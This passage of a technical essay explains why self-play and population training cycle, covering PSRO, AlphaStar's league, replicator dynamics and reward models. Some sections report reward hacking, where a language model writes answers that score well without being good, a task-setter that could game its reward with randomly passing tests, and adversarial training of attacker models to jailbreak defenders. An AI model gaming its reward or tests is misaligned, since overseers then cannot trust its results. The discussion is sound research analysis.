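No agent in the run is better than any other, since each loses every round to the throw that beats it. The population still improves, because its owner has more agents to choose from. Adding an agent can never lower the population's score, because the owner can leave it out of the mixture. In a game that Elo's formula fits, comparing two populations by this score amounts to comparing their best agents.

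Population performance can't distinguish the three weak agents near the centre of the disc from three strong ones on the rim, since a mixture of either group can average to the centre and tie. Balduzzi and colleagues add a second measure, effective diversity. This is the first agent's average winning margin when two agents are drawn at random from the equilibrium mixture, with ties and losses counted as zero. For rock, paper and scissors it is one third, because the first agent wins by 1 in three of the nine possible draws.

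This measure excludes diversity that doesn't help. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves it at one third, because the two copies share the original's weight. Adding a novice that loses to everyone also leaves it unchanged, because the equilibrium gives the novice no weight. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium uses only that agent, and the effective diversity is zero.

### Training agents on their strengths

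The rectified variant of PSRO is designed to increase effective diversity. Each agent in the equilibrium mixture trains a successor against only the members of the mixture that the agent already beats or ties. In rock-paper-scissors, rock's successor trains against rock and scissors, paper's against paper and rock, and scissors' against scissors and paper.

Working on weaknesses usually helps people improve, but if all three agents in the disc game do it, they become more alike and less able to exploit a one-sided opponent. Training rock against paper moves it inwards and makes it more like scissors, whereas training it against scissors moves it outwards, towards a more decisive version of rock.

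Balduzzi and colleagues compared the methods on Blotto, with ten units to divide between three fields, and on a smoother game called differentiable Lotto, in which agents place servers near customers. Each method had the same training budget, and they compared the resulting populations by relative population performance:

- The rectified variant beat self-play, fictitious play and standard PSRO in both games, over a wide range of budgets.
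- Fictitious play and standard PSRO did about equally well.
- Self-play did worst when only its final agent counted.
- With all its agents kept as a population, self-play slightly beat fictitious play and standard PSRO on Blotto. It was still last on differentiable Lotto, but by less.

The last result suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping old agents. Self-play that cycles through strategies produces the agents needed for a balanced mixture along the way. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two rounds of self-play produce the same population as two rounds of PSRO.

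The rectified variant can miss a strategy that is better than the whole population. Perez Nieves and colleagues illustrate this by adding to rock-paper-scissors a fourth strategy that scores 0.4 against each of the other three. When the population already has rock, paper and scissors, standard PSRO trains against all three and finds the fourth strategy, because it averages 0.4 while the others average zero. In the rectified variant, rock trains against an even mix of rock and scissors. Rock averages 0.5 against that mix and the fourth strategy only 0.4, so training produces another rock. The same happens with paper and scissors, so training stops without finding the fourth strategy.

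Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that if every agent has a narrow weakness that no other agent shares, the rectified variant can fill the population with specialists that each exploit one opponent. Perez Nieves and colleagues instead reward a new agent for beating the mixture and for getting different results than the existing agents do. Across tens of games, their method was at least as hard to exploit as the PSRO methods they compared it with, and usually harder.

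### How large does the population have to be?

Czarnecki and colleagues work out how many checkpoints a trainer needs to keep, using a simplified spinning top made of separate layers. Every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in the layers below it, so cycles can occur only within a layer. The layers get wider towards the middle and narrower towards the top.

Fixed-memory fictitious play keeps a pool of fixed size and, at each step, replaces one member with a new strategy that beats every current member. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process converges if the pool is large enough. If the strongest member is above the widest layer, the pool must be at least as large as that member's layer, and if every member is below the widest layer, the pool must be at least as large as the widest layer.

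In the proof, a new strategy must beat every member of the pool, including the strongest, so it can't come from a lower layer than that member. It also can't already be in the pool, because no strategy beats itself. If the oldest members leave first, the pool therefore either moves to a higher layer or fills with different strategies from the same layer. Once it contains the whole layer, only a strategy from a higher layer can beat every member.

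Suppose a champion strategy beats rock, paper and scissors. With a pool of one, training can cycle through the other three forever. The theorem guarantees that a pool of three will reach the champion. Here a pool of two is enough, because only the champion beats both rock and paper.

In practice, nobody knows how wide the layers are. Finding out would mean searching the entire game tree, and a computer that could do that could solve the game directly. The widest layer may also be far too large for any pool, since Go contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies. Real games don't divide neatly into layers, and a training run may fail to find a strategy that beats the whole pool even if one exists.

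The theorem helps explain why small pools can work for agents that start high up the spinning top, where the layers should be narrower.

Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training on their tables of results from real games. They started with a pool of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the pool on average. Small pools got stuck in cycles, but above a critical size, the pool reached the best strategies in almost every real game. In the disc game, no pool size prevented cycling, because the game has no overall ranking of strategies. In a fully transitive game, a pool of one was enough. The critical sizes apply to tables of about 1,000 sampled strategies, so they don't show how many checkpoints are needed to train on the full game.

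### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 2019 with a league whose members had different roles. StarCraft II has three races, each with its own units, and the league had four learning agents for each race. All twelve began as copies of agents trained to imitate people using 971,000 recorded games. As they trained, they added frozen copies of themselves, which Vinyals and colleagues call players, to the league. By the end of training, there were almost 900 players.

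| Role | Number | Opponents | When it adds a copy | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, favouring the hardest; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, plus past main agents of similar strength if it wins less than 20% | After beating all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or after 4 billion steps | Restarts as the human imitator |
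| League exploiter | 6 | All past players, favouring the hardest | After beating every player more than 70% of the time, or after 2 billion steps | Restarts with a 25% chance |

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, even if it is weak at StarCraft in general. Its frozen copy then stays in the league, and prioritised sampling keeps matching the main agents against it until they learn to beat it. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every agent in the league, including the exploiters. Restarting an exploiter encourages it to find a new weakness instead of refining its attack on the old one.

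The league's Nash equilibrium put most of its weight on recent players, whereas cycling would have kept old players useful or made them useful again. A copy of one main agent joined the equilibrium when it was created on day 20, but newer players had completely replaced it five days later. As training went on, the main agents also won more often against test agents trained to follow 17 strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. DeepMind had kept these test agents out of the league, but they weren't fully independent opponents because they came from similar training and the same human data.

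The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official online ladder. This ranking is stronger evidence of general skill than any rating from within the league, but it is weaker evidence that AlphaStar was hard to exploit, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and its opponents could not study it over repeated games.

### When Elo and the worst result disagree

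Vinyals and colleagues also compared training schemes in a smaller experiment with one race, one map and 10 billion training steps. They measured each agent's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents, using 11,000 games per rating. They also recorded its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over the course of training:

| Opponents in training | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
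|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play has a much higher Elo rating than either method that used only past versions. But it is clearly the worst of the four when each is judged by its result against its most difficult predecessor, to which self-play lost more often than it won on average. Adding past opponents to self-play raised its rating by just 21 points, so a trainer who looked only at the ratings would see almost no reason to do it.

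Those 21 points are also close to the margin of error. The paper's Elo formula uses base e instead of base 10, so a 400-point lead means a 73% win rate, not 91%. On that scale, chance could shift each rating by about 15 points even with 11,000 games. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap of 25 percentage points in the worst results.

A plausible reason for the disagreement is that self-play gives the agent well-matched opponents but no practice against older styles, while playing only past versions gives it that practice against opponents that are less well matched. The half-and-half scheme provided most of both benefits.

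Next they added exploiters:

| League | Main agent's Elo | Population performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

Here, exploiters helped by both measures. But the test agents included early players from the full league, so agents that had practised against exploiters may have had an advantage.

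Human data made a much larger difference than the choice of opponents. Without it, the agent trained with the half-and-half scheme reached 149 Elo, below the game's "very easy" built-in player at 418. The league was refining agents that already knew a wide range of human strategies, so the experiment doesn't show whether a league could have found those strategies from scratch.

### What a league costs

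Each of AlphaStar's twelve learning agents used 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, about 46 chip-years in total. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, so three quarters of the chips trained agents that DeepMind never intended to use as its final players. Each learning agent also played 16,000 games at once, or 192,000 across the league.

Measuring win rates between all the players in a league also takes a lot of computation. A table for 900 players has about 405,000 pairings, and at 500 games each it would take about 200 million games. AlphaStar's league kept running estimates of win rates and used extra computers to play evaluation games. Balduzzi and colleagues left the computation used for evaluation out of their comparison because their populations were small. PSRO needs results for each new agent against the existing population, which takes many games when the population is large, while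 self-play can train without a table.

The extra agents are worth the compute only if playing against them improves the main agents. Prioritised sampling reduces the waste by giving almost no games to old agents that are easy to beat, but an exploiter whose strategy works against only one version of the main agent may still use compute without improving later versions.

### Five methods on Street Fighter

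Zihan Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares five methods on the fighting game Street Fighter II. The comparison first appeared in a 2024 conference paper, and this is not the Ding who wrote the badminton study. Both sides control the same character in every match, and all five methods started from an agent that had trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. The independent method trains each side against the other's latest version. The two-speed method does the same, but one side learns much faster than the other.

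Zihan Ding rated the top agents from each method together with the built-in opponents. For each method's highest-rated agents, a new agent then trained solely to beat them:

| Method | Training steps in millions (left / right) | Best Elo (left / right) | New opponent's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-speed | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
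| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent | – | 1,395 / 1,541 | not tested |

The league and PSRO produced the highest-rated agents. Fictitious self-play used more than five times as many training steps as the independent method, but its agents rated no higher. The league used about fourteen times as many, but only its left-side agent rated above the built-in opponent.

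These ratings don't show whether the league is better than PSRO. The league leads by 420 points on the left but trails by 14 on the right. Zihan Ding suggests that unstable training or chance may explain the differences between the two sides. The methods also had different amounts of training, although the independent agents stopped training only when their ratings had levelled off.

The last column is far less encouraging than the ratings, because the new opponent won at least 88% of the time even against the best agents from the league and PSRO. It won 99% against the agent that all five methods started from, so training against other agents made the agents only slightly harder to exploit.

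This test used one agent from each population, which is somewhat unfair to PSRO and fictitious self-play because their theoretical guarantees apply to a mixture of agents. A mixture might have done better, but Zihan Ding didn't test one.

People also found weaknesses in the agents. The agents sometimes defended sensibly against human attacks, but a player who stayed on the defensive and used well-timed low kicks could beat them fairly consistently.

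## Where does the comparison with evolving populations fail?

The replicator equation describes a fixed set of strategies that spread by copying, never return after dying out, and earn payoffs from a table that never changes. Self-play training violates all four assumptions. Cycling can continue despite the first three differences, although it may slow down, fade, or end when training finds a strategy that beats every strategy in the cycle. The difference in rewards matters most because, if rewards change during training or the two sides have different goals, a cycle can appear between just two strategies, and learning can also stop without any cycle.

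### Training invents new strategies

Under the replicator equation, a population can only change the proportions of the strategies it started with. Training keeps producing new agents, and one of them may beat every agent in an existing cycle. The Core War champions, for example, kept getting stronger while they cycled. The prediction that old strategies come back therefore holds only until training finds a better one.

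A new strategy can also reveal a cycle that nobody had noticed. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a partly observed cycle. Researchers cannot rule this out from any table of results without further assumptions about the game.

In the disc game with steps of 0.1, the starting agent and its first 31 successors form a perfect ranking. A trainer who stopped there would find no upsets in 496 pairings, although the latest agent was halfway round a circle. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order when OpenAI trained attacking and defending language models together, with later attackers generally doing better against earlier defenders.

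Comparing unrelated agents exposes a cycle much sooner than comparing successive checkpoints. Agents on the rim of the disc appear to have a consistent ranking only if they all lie on the same half of the rim. For n agents at random points, the chance of this is n/2^(n−1), which is 75% for three agents, 31% for five and 2% for ten. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest training against random mixtures of opponents, which should eventually uncover every part of the game.

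### Gradient updates aren't copying

In the replicator equation, whole strategies spread by copying. Training instead adjusts one network's weights according to how the actions it tried turned out.

Suppose a network has one adjustable number for each throw in rock-paper-scissors, and plays each throw with a probability proportional to e raised to that number. If training follows the slope of the average payoff, the number for throw i grows at the rate x_i(f_i − f̄), where x_i is the throw's probability, f_i its payoff and f̄ the average payoff. Under the replicator equation, the rate would be f_i − f̄. The extra factor x_i appears because the network learns about a throw only when it tries it. If the network plays against a copy of itself and both play 98% rock, 1% paper and 1% scissors, the number for paper grows at a rate of about 0.01 instead of 0.97.

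This delays the comeback of a rare throw but doesn't end the cycle. The correction that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1 is S = r²f_r + p²f_p + s²f_s. Under this rule, the product rps grows at the relative rate −3S, and 1/r + 1/p + 1/s grows at the relative rate S. If the steps are tiny, rps × (1/r + 1/p + 1/s)³ therefore stays constant, and the network's probabilities follow a closed loop around equal shares.

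Real networks use the same weights in many situations, so one network can learn several strategies and choose between them. Suppose there are three StarCraft plans where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but a scout can identify each plan early enough to counter it. An agent that scouts and then picks the right counter beats all three, so training can stop cycling between them even though the plans still beat each other as before. When both players choose secretly at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors, scouting doesn't help and the network has to learn to randomise.

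When strategies share weights, an update that improves play against one style can worsen play against another. In an evolving population, copying a paper player doesn't affect how well rock players play. This forgetting is a source of cycles that the replicator equation leaves out. The recurrence proofs for gradual learners also assume a separate running total for each strategy, so they don't cover a network whose strategies share weights.

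### Old strategies can come back

A trainer can reload a checkpoint long after it was saved. Whether this stops a cycle depends on how often the learner plays each old opponent.

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors follows the replicator equation, but plays half its games against its own copy and half against an archive with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players. Every throw averages zero against the archive, so those games have no effect on the learner's mixture. The learner follows the same loop as in pure self-play, at half the speed.

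Now let the archive favour the opponents that the learner finds hardest. If the learner plays 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, each archived throw could get one third of the archive's games plus its own average score against the learner:

| Throw | Score against the learner | Share of the archive's games | What the learner earns by playing this throw against the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.1 | 23% | −0.5 |
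| Paper | +0.3 | 63% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | −0.2 | 13% | +0.4 |

With this weighting, a throw earns one minus three times its share of the learner's throws, so the learner's most common throw earns the least and its rarest earns the most. For very lopsided learners, the trainer would need a smaller correction, because a share of the games can't be negative. This penalty on common throws turns the closed loop into an inward spiral. The prioritised sampling in AlphaStar's league works on a similar principle.

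### Shaping bonuses

In Go, two frozen agents have a fixed chance of beating each other, so training adds rows and columns to the payoff table without changing existing entries. This is no longer true if trainers change what they reward, for example by adding a shaping bonus, which is an extra reward for something that usually helps an agent win, such as capturing a piece.

If a trainer adds a bonus of 0.5 to every win in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1.5 and a loss is still worth −1. The game is no longer zero-sum, and the population spirals in to equal shares of rock, paper and scissors rather than circling. A penalty of 0.5 on every loss would instead make it spiral out, though neither change affects which throw beats which.

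A bonus for one particular action moves the balance point. If playing rock earns an extra β whatever the result, the three throws earn the same when the shares are 1/3 rock, (1 + β)/3 paper and (1 − β)/3 scissors. With β = 0.3, the balance is 33% rock, 43% paper and 23% scissors, so a bonus for rock makes paper more common. The population circles this point, but in the real game, without the bonus, someone who always throws paper or always throws scissors wins an average of 0.1 per round against that mix.

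If β is greater than 1, rock earns more than paper against every possible mixture. Paper dies out, rock then drives out scissors, and training settles on rock, which loses every real game to paper.

Trainers may also phase bonuses out. Removing the bonus makes the balance point jump to equal thirds. If the population was resting at the balance point for β = 0.3, this jump makes it start to circle the new one, with each share swinging between about 22% and 46%.

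Not every bonus does this. If players lose their capture bonuses at the end of the game, their totals are the same as in the plain game.

### Retrained reward models

Language models often learn from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Trainers may retrain the reward model when the language model finds answers that score well without being good.

If a reward model overrates long answers, the language model trained on it learns to write them. People notice, and the trainers correct the reward model. If they overcorrect, the language model switches to short answers and the trainers have to correct the reward model the other way.

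Let y be the share of long answers and w the reward model's leaning towards them, both between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning no leaning. A simple model of this chase is

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2w − 1) and dw/dt = w(1 − w)(1 − 2y).

The product y(1 − y)w(1 − w) never changes. If training starts with y = 0.5 and w = 0.8, the product is 0.04, and both quantities swing between 20% and 80% indefinitely. If the reward model were fixed, the language model would settle on long answers. The cycle occurs without a second player or a circle of three strategies. Keeping the old comparisons in the reward model's training data would probably weaken the cycle, because the reward model would continue to train on the comparisons that led it to stop favouring long answers.

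### A learned judge and two different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together to make one of them safer. Their method, AdvGame, has an Attacker that rewords a request and a Defender that answers it. Another language model acts as the judge.

In a zero-sum version, the Attacker would win whenever the Defender failed. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the Attacker's task too easy, because it could win by making the Defender produce gibberish. They gave the two sides goals that aren't exact opposites:

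| Original request | The Defender's goal | The Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Give a helpful answer | Make the Defender avoid answering |
| Harmful | Avoid answering, and offer safe, related information | Make the Defender comply |

Gibberish now helps neither side.

The judge compares two answers and picks the better one, because language models do this more reliably than they give scores. To turn these choices into rewards, the main version of AdvGame assumes they follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score. A judge's preferences can form a cycle just as game results can, and a model that keeps switching to the preferred answer could then cycle through the same answers even if its opponent never changed. Paulus and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption.

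They derive a unique equilibrium for the game. A penalty for straying from a reference model gives each side a single best choice instead of several equally good ones. The Defender sees the Attacker's wording before it answers, so its best answer to each wording doesn't depend on how often the Attacker uses it. The Attacker then has one best choice against that Defender. If this is right, neither side has a reason to keep changing.

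However, the derivation lets the Defender's best answer depend on the original request, which the Defender doesn't see. If the same wording could come from a harmless request or a harmful one, the two sides could chase each other:

1. The Defender helps whenever it sees the wording.
2. The Attacker uses the wording for harmful requests.
3. The Defender stops helping.
4. The Attacker uses the wording for harmless requests, and the Defender goes back to helping.

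AdvGame limits this by making the Attacker lose if its rewording changes what the request means. The derivation also treats each wording separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them.

The trained Defender was more helpful and harder to trick than the model it started from. Paulus and colleagues generated its practice games with running averages of the two models' weights, which they found much more stable than using only the latest weights. This resembles training against past opponents, although averaging weights isn't the same as averaging strategies.

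### A task-setter that can stop the learning

Self-play can also end with one side unable to gain by changing its strategy. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model in two roles. As the task-setter, the model puts a bug into real software and removes the tests that would expose it. As the solver, it tries to repair the bug, typically in eight separate attempts.

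The solver earns +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If a fraction s of the solver's attempts succeed, the setter earns 1 − 1.8s, but it loses 0.8 if they all succeed or all fail. The setter loses 1 if its bug is invalid.

These rewards are almost zero-sum for most bugs. The solver averages 2s − 1 per attempt, so the two rewards add up to only 0.2s. The exception is a bug that nobody solves, for which the setter loses 0.8 and the solver loses 1.

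The setter therefore does best with bugs that are hard but solvable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the setter's expected reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

The last term penalizes the risk that all eight attempts fail. The reward peaks at about 0.37 when p is about 26% (Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 20%).

An ordinary bug earns the setter less reward as the solver improves. If the solver's chance of fixing it rises from 26% to 75%, the setter's reward falls from 0.37 to −0.35, so the setter has to find harder bugs. But a setter with enough freedom could write a test that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver does. It would earn the maximum reward of 0.37 against every solver, so training would give it no incentive to change. The solver would learn nothing useful, and both sides' rewards would stay constant.

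Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy. They also describe a "tunnel-vision" setter that doesn't need to tamper with tests. It could set only long multiplication problems and add digits as the solver improves, which keeps the success rate at its target. The solver would get better at long multiplication but practise nothing else.

The real training run didn't end this way. The model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It also did better than the same starting model trained on problems that people had written or selected. These results are good evidence that the method works but a weak test of the theory, because the run had only 150 training steps and its prompts told the setter what kinds of bug to make. Rewarding the setter for any valid bug, however many attempts solved it, worked almost as well,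 so the contest between the two roles probably contributed little. With a plainer prompt, the setter tended to make trivial one-line changes, which suggests that the tasks can easily become narrow.

Wei and colleagues expect more self-play to lead to stronger play in Go or chess, but in their own game they recommend preventing the setter from reaching its best strategy by keeping it close to its instructions and basing its tasks on varied, real software.

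They also warn that self-play may not prepare an agent for outside opponents. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against anyone, but this guarantee does not hold in other games. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Accepting any positive offer is the best play, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. An agent trained only against copies of itself could therefore badly misjudge what people will accept.

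### Theory for changing payoffs

A fixed game doesn't have to be zero-sum for learners to cycle. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) uses a known method to split any finite game into a part where the players' interests align and a part where they conflict. In games with only the conflicting part, players who use multiplicative weights with tiny steps keep returning close to where they started. This isn't guaranteed in games with both parts.

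Payoffs that respond to the population can create cycles by themselves. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, model a population with a shared resource that cooperators restore and defectors use up. When the resource is plentiful, defecting has the higher payoff, so defectors spread and exhaust it. Once it is scarce, cooperating has the higher payoff, and cooperators spread and restore it.

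With two strategies and a fixed payoff table, the replicator equation can't cycle, because the share of the population using one strategy describes the whole population and can only move towards a resting point. If payoffs also depend on the state of a resource, that state is a second variable, and the two can cycle together.

The outcome depends on two ratios. The first, for a plentiful resource, is the advantage of defecting against a defector divided by the advantage of defecting against a cooperator. The second, for a scarce resource, is the advantage of cooperating against a defector divided by the advantage of cooperating against a cooperator. If the first ratio is larger, the swings grow and the population spends ever longer near the extremes. If it is smaller, the population settles at a steady mixture. In Weitz and colleagues' simplest case, the ratios are equal and the dynamics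 follow closed loops, so the model has the same three outcomes as rock-paper-scissors with a fixed payoff table.

In one example, the ratios are 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and 0.25/1.5 = 0.17, so the swings grow. A cooperator who meets a defector when the resource is scarce earns 1. If that payoff were above 1.5, the second ratio would exceed the first and the swings would die out.

The speed of the feedback can matter too. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* finds that it is critical when the environment also changes by itself, though it doesn't affect whether the swings persist in Weitz and colleagues' model. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), where each place has its own resource, the swings settle into a steady state if the resources update quickly enough. How often trainers update a reward model might similarly determine whether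 training goes in cycles, although these are models of shared resources, not neural networks.

*Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) gives a general way to analyse payoffs that react to the players. It treats the environment as an extra player, which turns the changing game into a larger fixed one. In its rock-paper-scissors example, the payoffs shift against whichever strategy is common. The same happens in the example with long and short answers, but without the rock-paper-scissors cycle.

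Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, studied payoffs that change on an outside schedule, such as the seasons. The two sets of results compare with those for a fixed table as follows, all for learners that change in infinitely small steps:

| Payoffs | When play keeps returning close to its start | Whether the average mixture approaches equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
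| Fixed and zero-sum | An equilibrium uses every strategy | Yes |
| React to the players (Skoulakis and colleagues) | The larger game is zero-sum after multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive constant, and has an equilibrium that uses every strategy | Yes, if that equilibrium is the only one |
| Repeat on a schedule (Fiez and colleagues) | The game is always zero-sum, and an equilibrium that uses every strategy stays the same throughout | Not always |

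If the stakes change on a schedule, a population's average over time can differ from the equilibrium, because players change strategy more slowly when the stakes are low. Suppose a population is following a small loop in rock-paper-scissors, and the stakes fall to a third for the second half of every lap. The population spends three times as long in that half, so its average lies about a third of the loop's radius away from equal shares. The equilibrium is still equal shares, so an opponent could exploit a random pick from all the checkpoints. Fiez and colleagues prove that in two-player games the average payoff still approaches its equilibrium value.

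Gradient learners are guaranteed to keep returning to their starting point only if the schedule repeats and the equilibrium stays fixed. Fiez and colleagues give counterexamples in which learners stop returning when either condition fails. The bonus for rock moves the equilibrium, and phasing the bonus out for good means the schedule doesn't repeat.

Skoulakis and colleagues suggest applying their result to populations of trained agents like DeepMind's by treating the rule that replaces old agents as an extra player, which chooses among a large set of possible payoff tables. They acknowledge that this doesn't capture the whole system. The model must include every possible table from the start, but a trainer doesn't know in advance which strategies will emerge during training.

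Even where recurrence holds, a trainer might never see it. In a simulation with 64 players, Skoulakis and colleagues saw a rough return to the starting point within several hundred steps, but a close return took more than 100,000. The expected wait can grow exponentially with the number of players, so a run that never visibly repeats is weak evidence against cycling.

The learning rule can also determine whether play settles. Extra-gradient learners take a trial step, measure the slope there, and use it for the real step. Optimistic learners skip the trial step and predict the next slope from recent ones. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (2023) finds that extra-gradient can converge when the payoffs keep changing, in cases where optimistic learning does not. But in experiments from *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (2023),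 where the payoffs changed by smaller and smaller amounts, optimistic learners appeared to approach equilibrium, though slowly.
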